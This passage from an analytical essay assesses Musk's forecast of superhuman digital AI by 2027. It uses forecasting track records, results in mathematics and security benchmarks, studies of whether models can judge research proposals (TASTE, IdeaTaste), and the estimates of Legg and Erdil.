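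Other forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, the opposite of Musk's mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly expected too little. Leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much, and Todd suggests that their six-month predictions tended to take six to 18 months to come true.

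If Musk's sixteen months stretched by the same factor, his forecast would come true between the end of 2027 and August 2030. This calculation is crude because Todd's rule describes short forecasts by company leaders as a group, and Musk may be less accurate than the rest. But someone can think Musk's date is wrong and still expect very capable AI within a few years.

### From finding flaws to all digital work

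Finding serious flaws used to require rare expertise, and general-purpose AI models can now do it. This is the best argument for connecting hacking with all digital work, since such models might also become able to do other kinds of expert work, perhaps quickly.

Recent results in mathematics support this argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. In September, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a proof obtained with Anthropic's Claude and written in Lean, a language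 that lets a computer check every step.

Some methods also carry over from one field to the other. An OpenAI model found the WordPress flaw using a prompt adapted from one for a mathematics problem.

But a machine can check the results of hacking and mathematics, unlike those of many other kinds of work. An attack either gets into the test server or fails, and Lean rejects a faulty proof, so an agent can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. Developers can also train a model on such tasks automatically by rewarding it whenever it passes the check.

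Even a low success rate is valuable when a checker can identify the correct answers. In October, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems and published solutions or progress on 372 of them (about 9%), according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* and Retraction Watch. Mathematicians were glad to have the 372 and could ignore the rest. A law firm would have no use for a system that gave sound advice 9% of the time unless someone could identify the sound advice.

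Lawyers may not learn for years whether their advice was sound, and a manager may never find out whether another plan would have worked better. A lot of work falls between these cases and a Lean proof, because a machine can check only part of it. A machine can check that accounts balance and that a program passes its tests, but the program may still be the wrong one for the customer. How far Musk's forecast comes true by the end of 2027 probably depends on how well developers can train models for work that machines can check only partly or not at all.

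There is evidence that models are improving outside mathematics and code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed no more moves than people did in the organisation's unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of moves, because players must work out the rules by exploring. The result weakens the objection that AI can only do what it has practised, although a computer can score these games, as it can mathematics and code.

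Models do less well on ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general ranking of AI models. This is closer to a direct test of Musk's forecast than any mathematics result, and a competent employee is a much lower bar than Stockfish. However, the test covered only one organisation's work, judged by its own standard, and Musk's deadline was still more than a year away.

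### Can models judge research proposals?

Choosing which research to do is an example of digital work that a machine can't check. A researcher may need months to find out whether a proposal was worth pursuing, and never learns what rejected proposals would have produced.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models make this choice in AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals, and experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and could change their scores. The final test used only scores that the researchers were strongly confident in, and included the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

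Each item is a pair of proposals, and a model passes if it picks the one the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best model in August, did so for 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as random guessing, although both were among the best models at other work.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so Fable 5 might be no better than chance or not far behind the researchers. It did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seem to have given too much weight to how well each one fitted the question.

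The human figure is also an estimate, which Baig and colleagues made by comparing scores that different people had given to the two proposals in a pair. For the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Before discussing the proposals, however, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so judging the proposals is hard for people too. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on the LessWrong forum objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

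A more basic problem is that *TASTE* treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. *TASTE* can therefore show that a model's judgment falls short of a human's, but not that it is superhuman. For work like this, Musk's forecast might come true without anyone being able to prove it, at least until the chosen projects had succeeded or failed.

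Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang reported in November that in a rerun, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. The differences could be noise, but strength in mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment of research.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) covers a related skill, coming up with research proposals. The study gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models took up much the same topics and methods as the scientists but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans.

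Similarity to published work is an imperfect measure, since a good idea may be new, so *IdeaTaste* also includes a review by experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI. They rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap on chances of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared got the lowest ratings, so the models probably hadn't found opportunities that people had missed.

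### Legg's and Erdil's estimates

Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, gave an estimate on 25 November with the same deadline as Musk's. According to Digg, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, provisionally 65%. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. This is a much lower standard than Musk's, because most people are not expert programmers or lawyers.

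An AI that was superhuman at everything digital would almost certainly also count as Minimal AGI. Legg's 65% therefore implies a lower chance for Musk's forecast, probably much lower. Legg's estimate still supports part of Musk's forecast, since it implies that a very broadly capable AI is more likely than not by the end of 2027.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI so quickly that each advance speeds up the next. Erdil's level of ability is close to Musk's, and his deadline is a year later. However, the 20% doesn't include the chance that AI reaches that level through steadier progress.

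Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. If that includes physical work, as the term usually does, it covers much more than Musk's forecast, and the 13-year gap between their dates overstates their disagreement about digital work.
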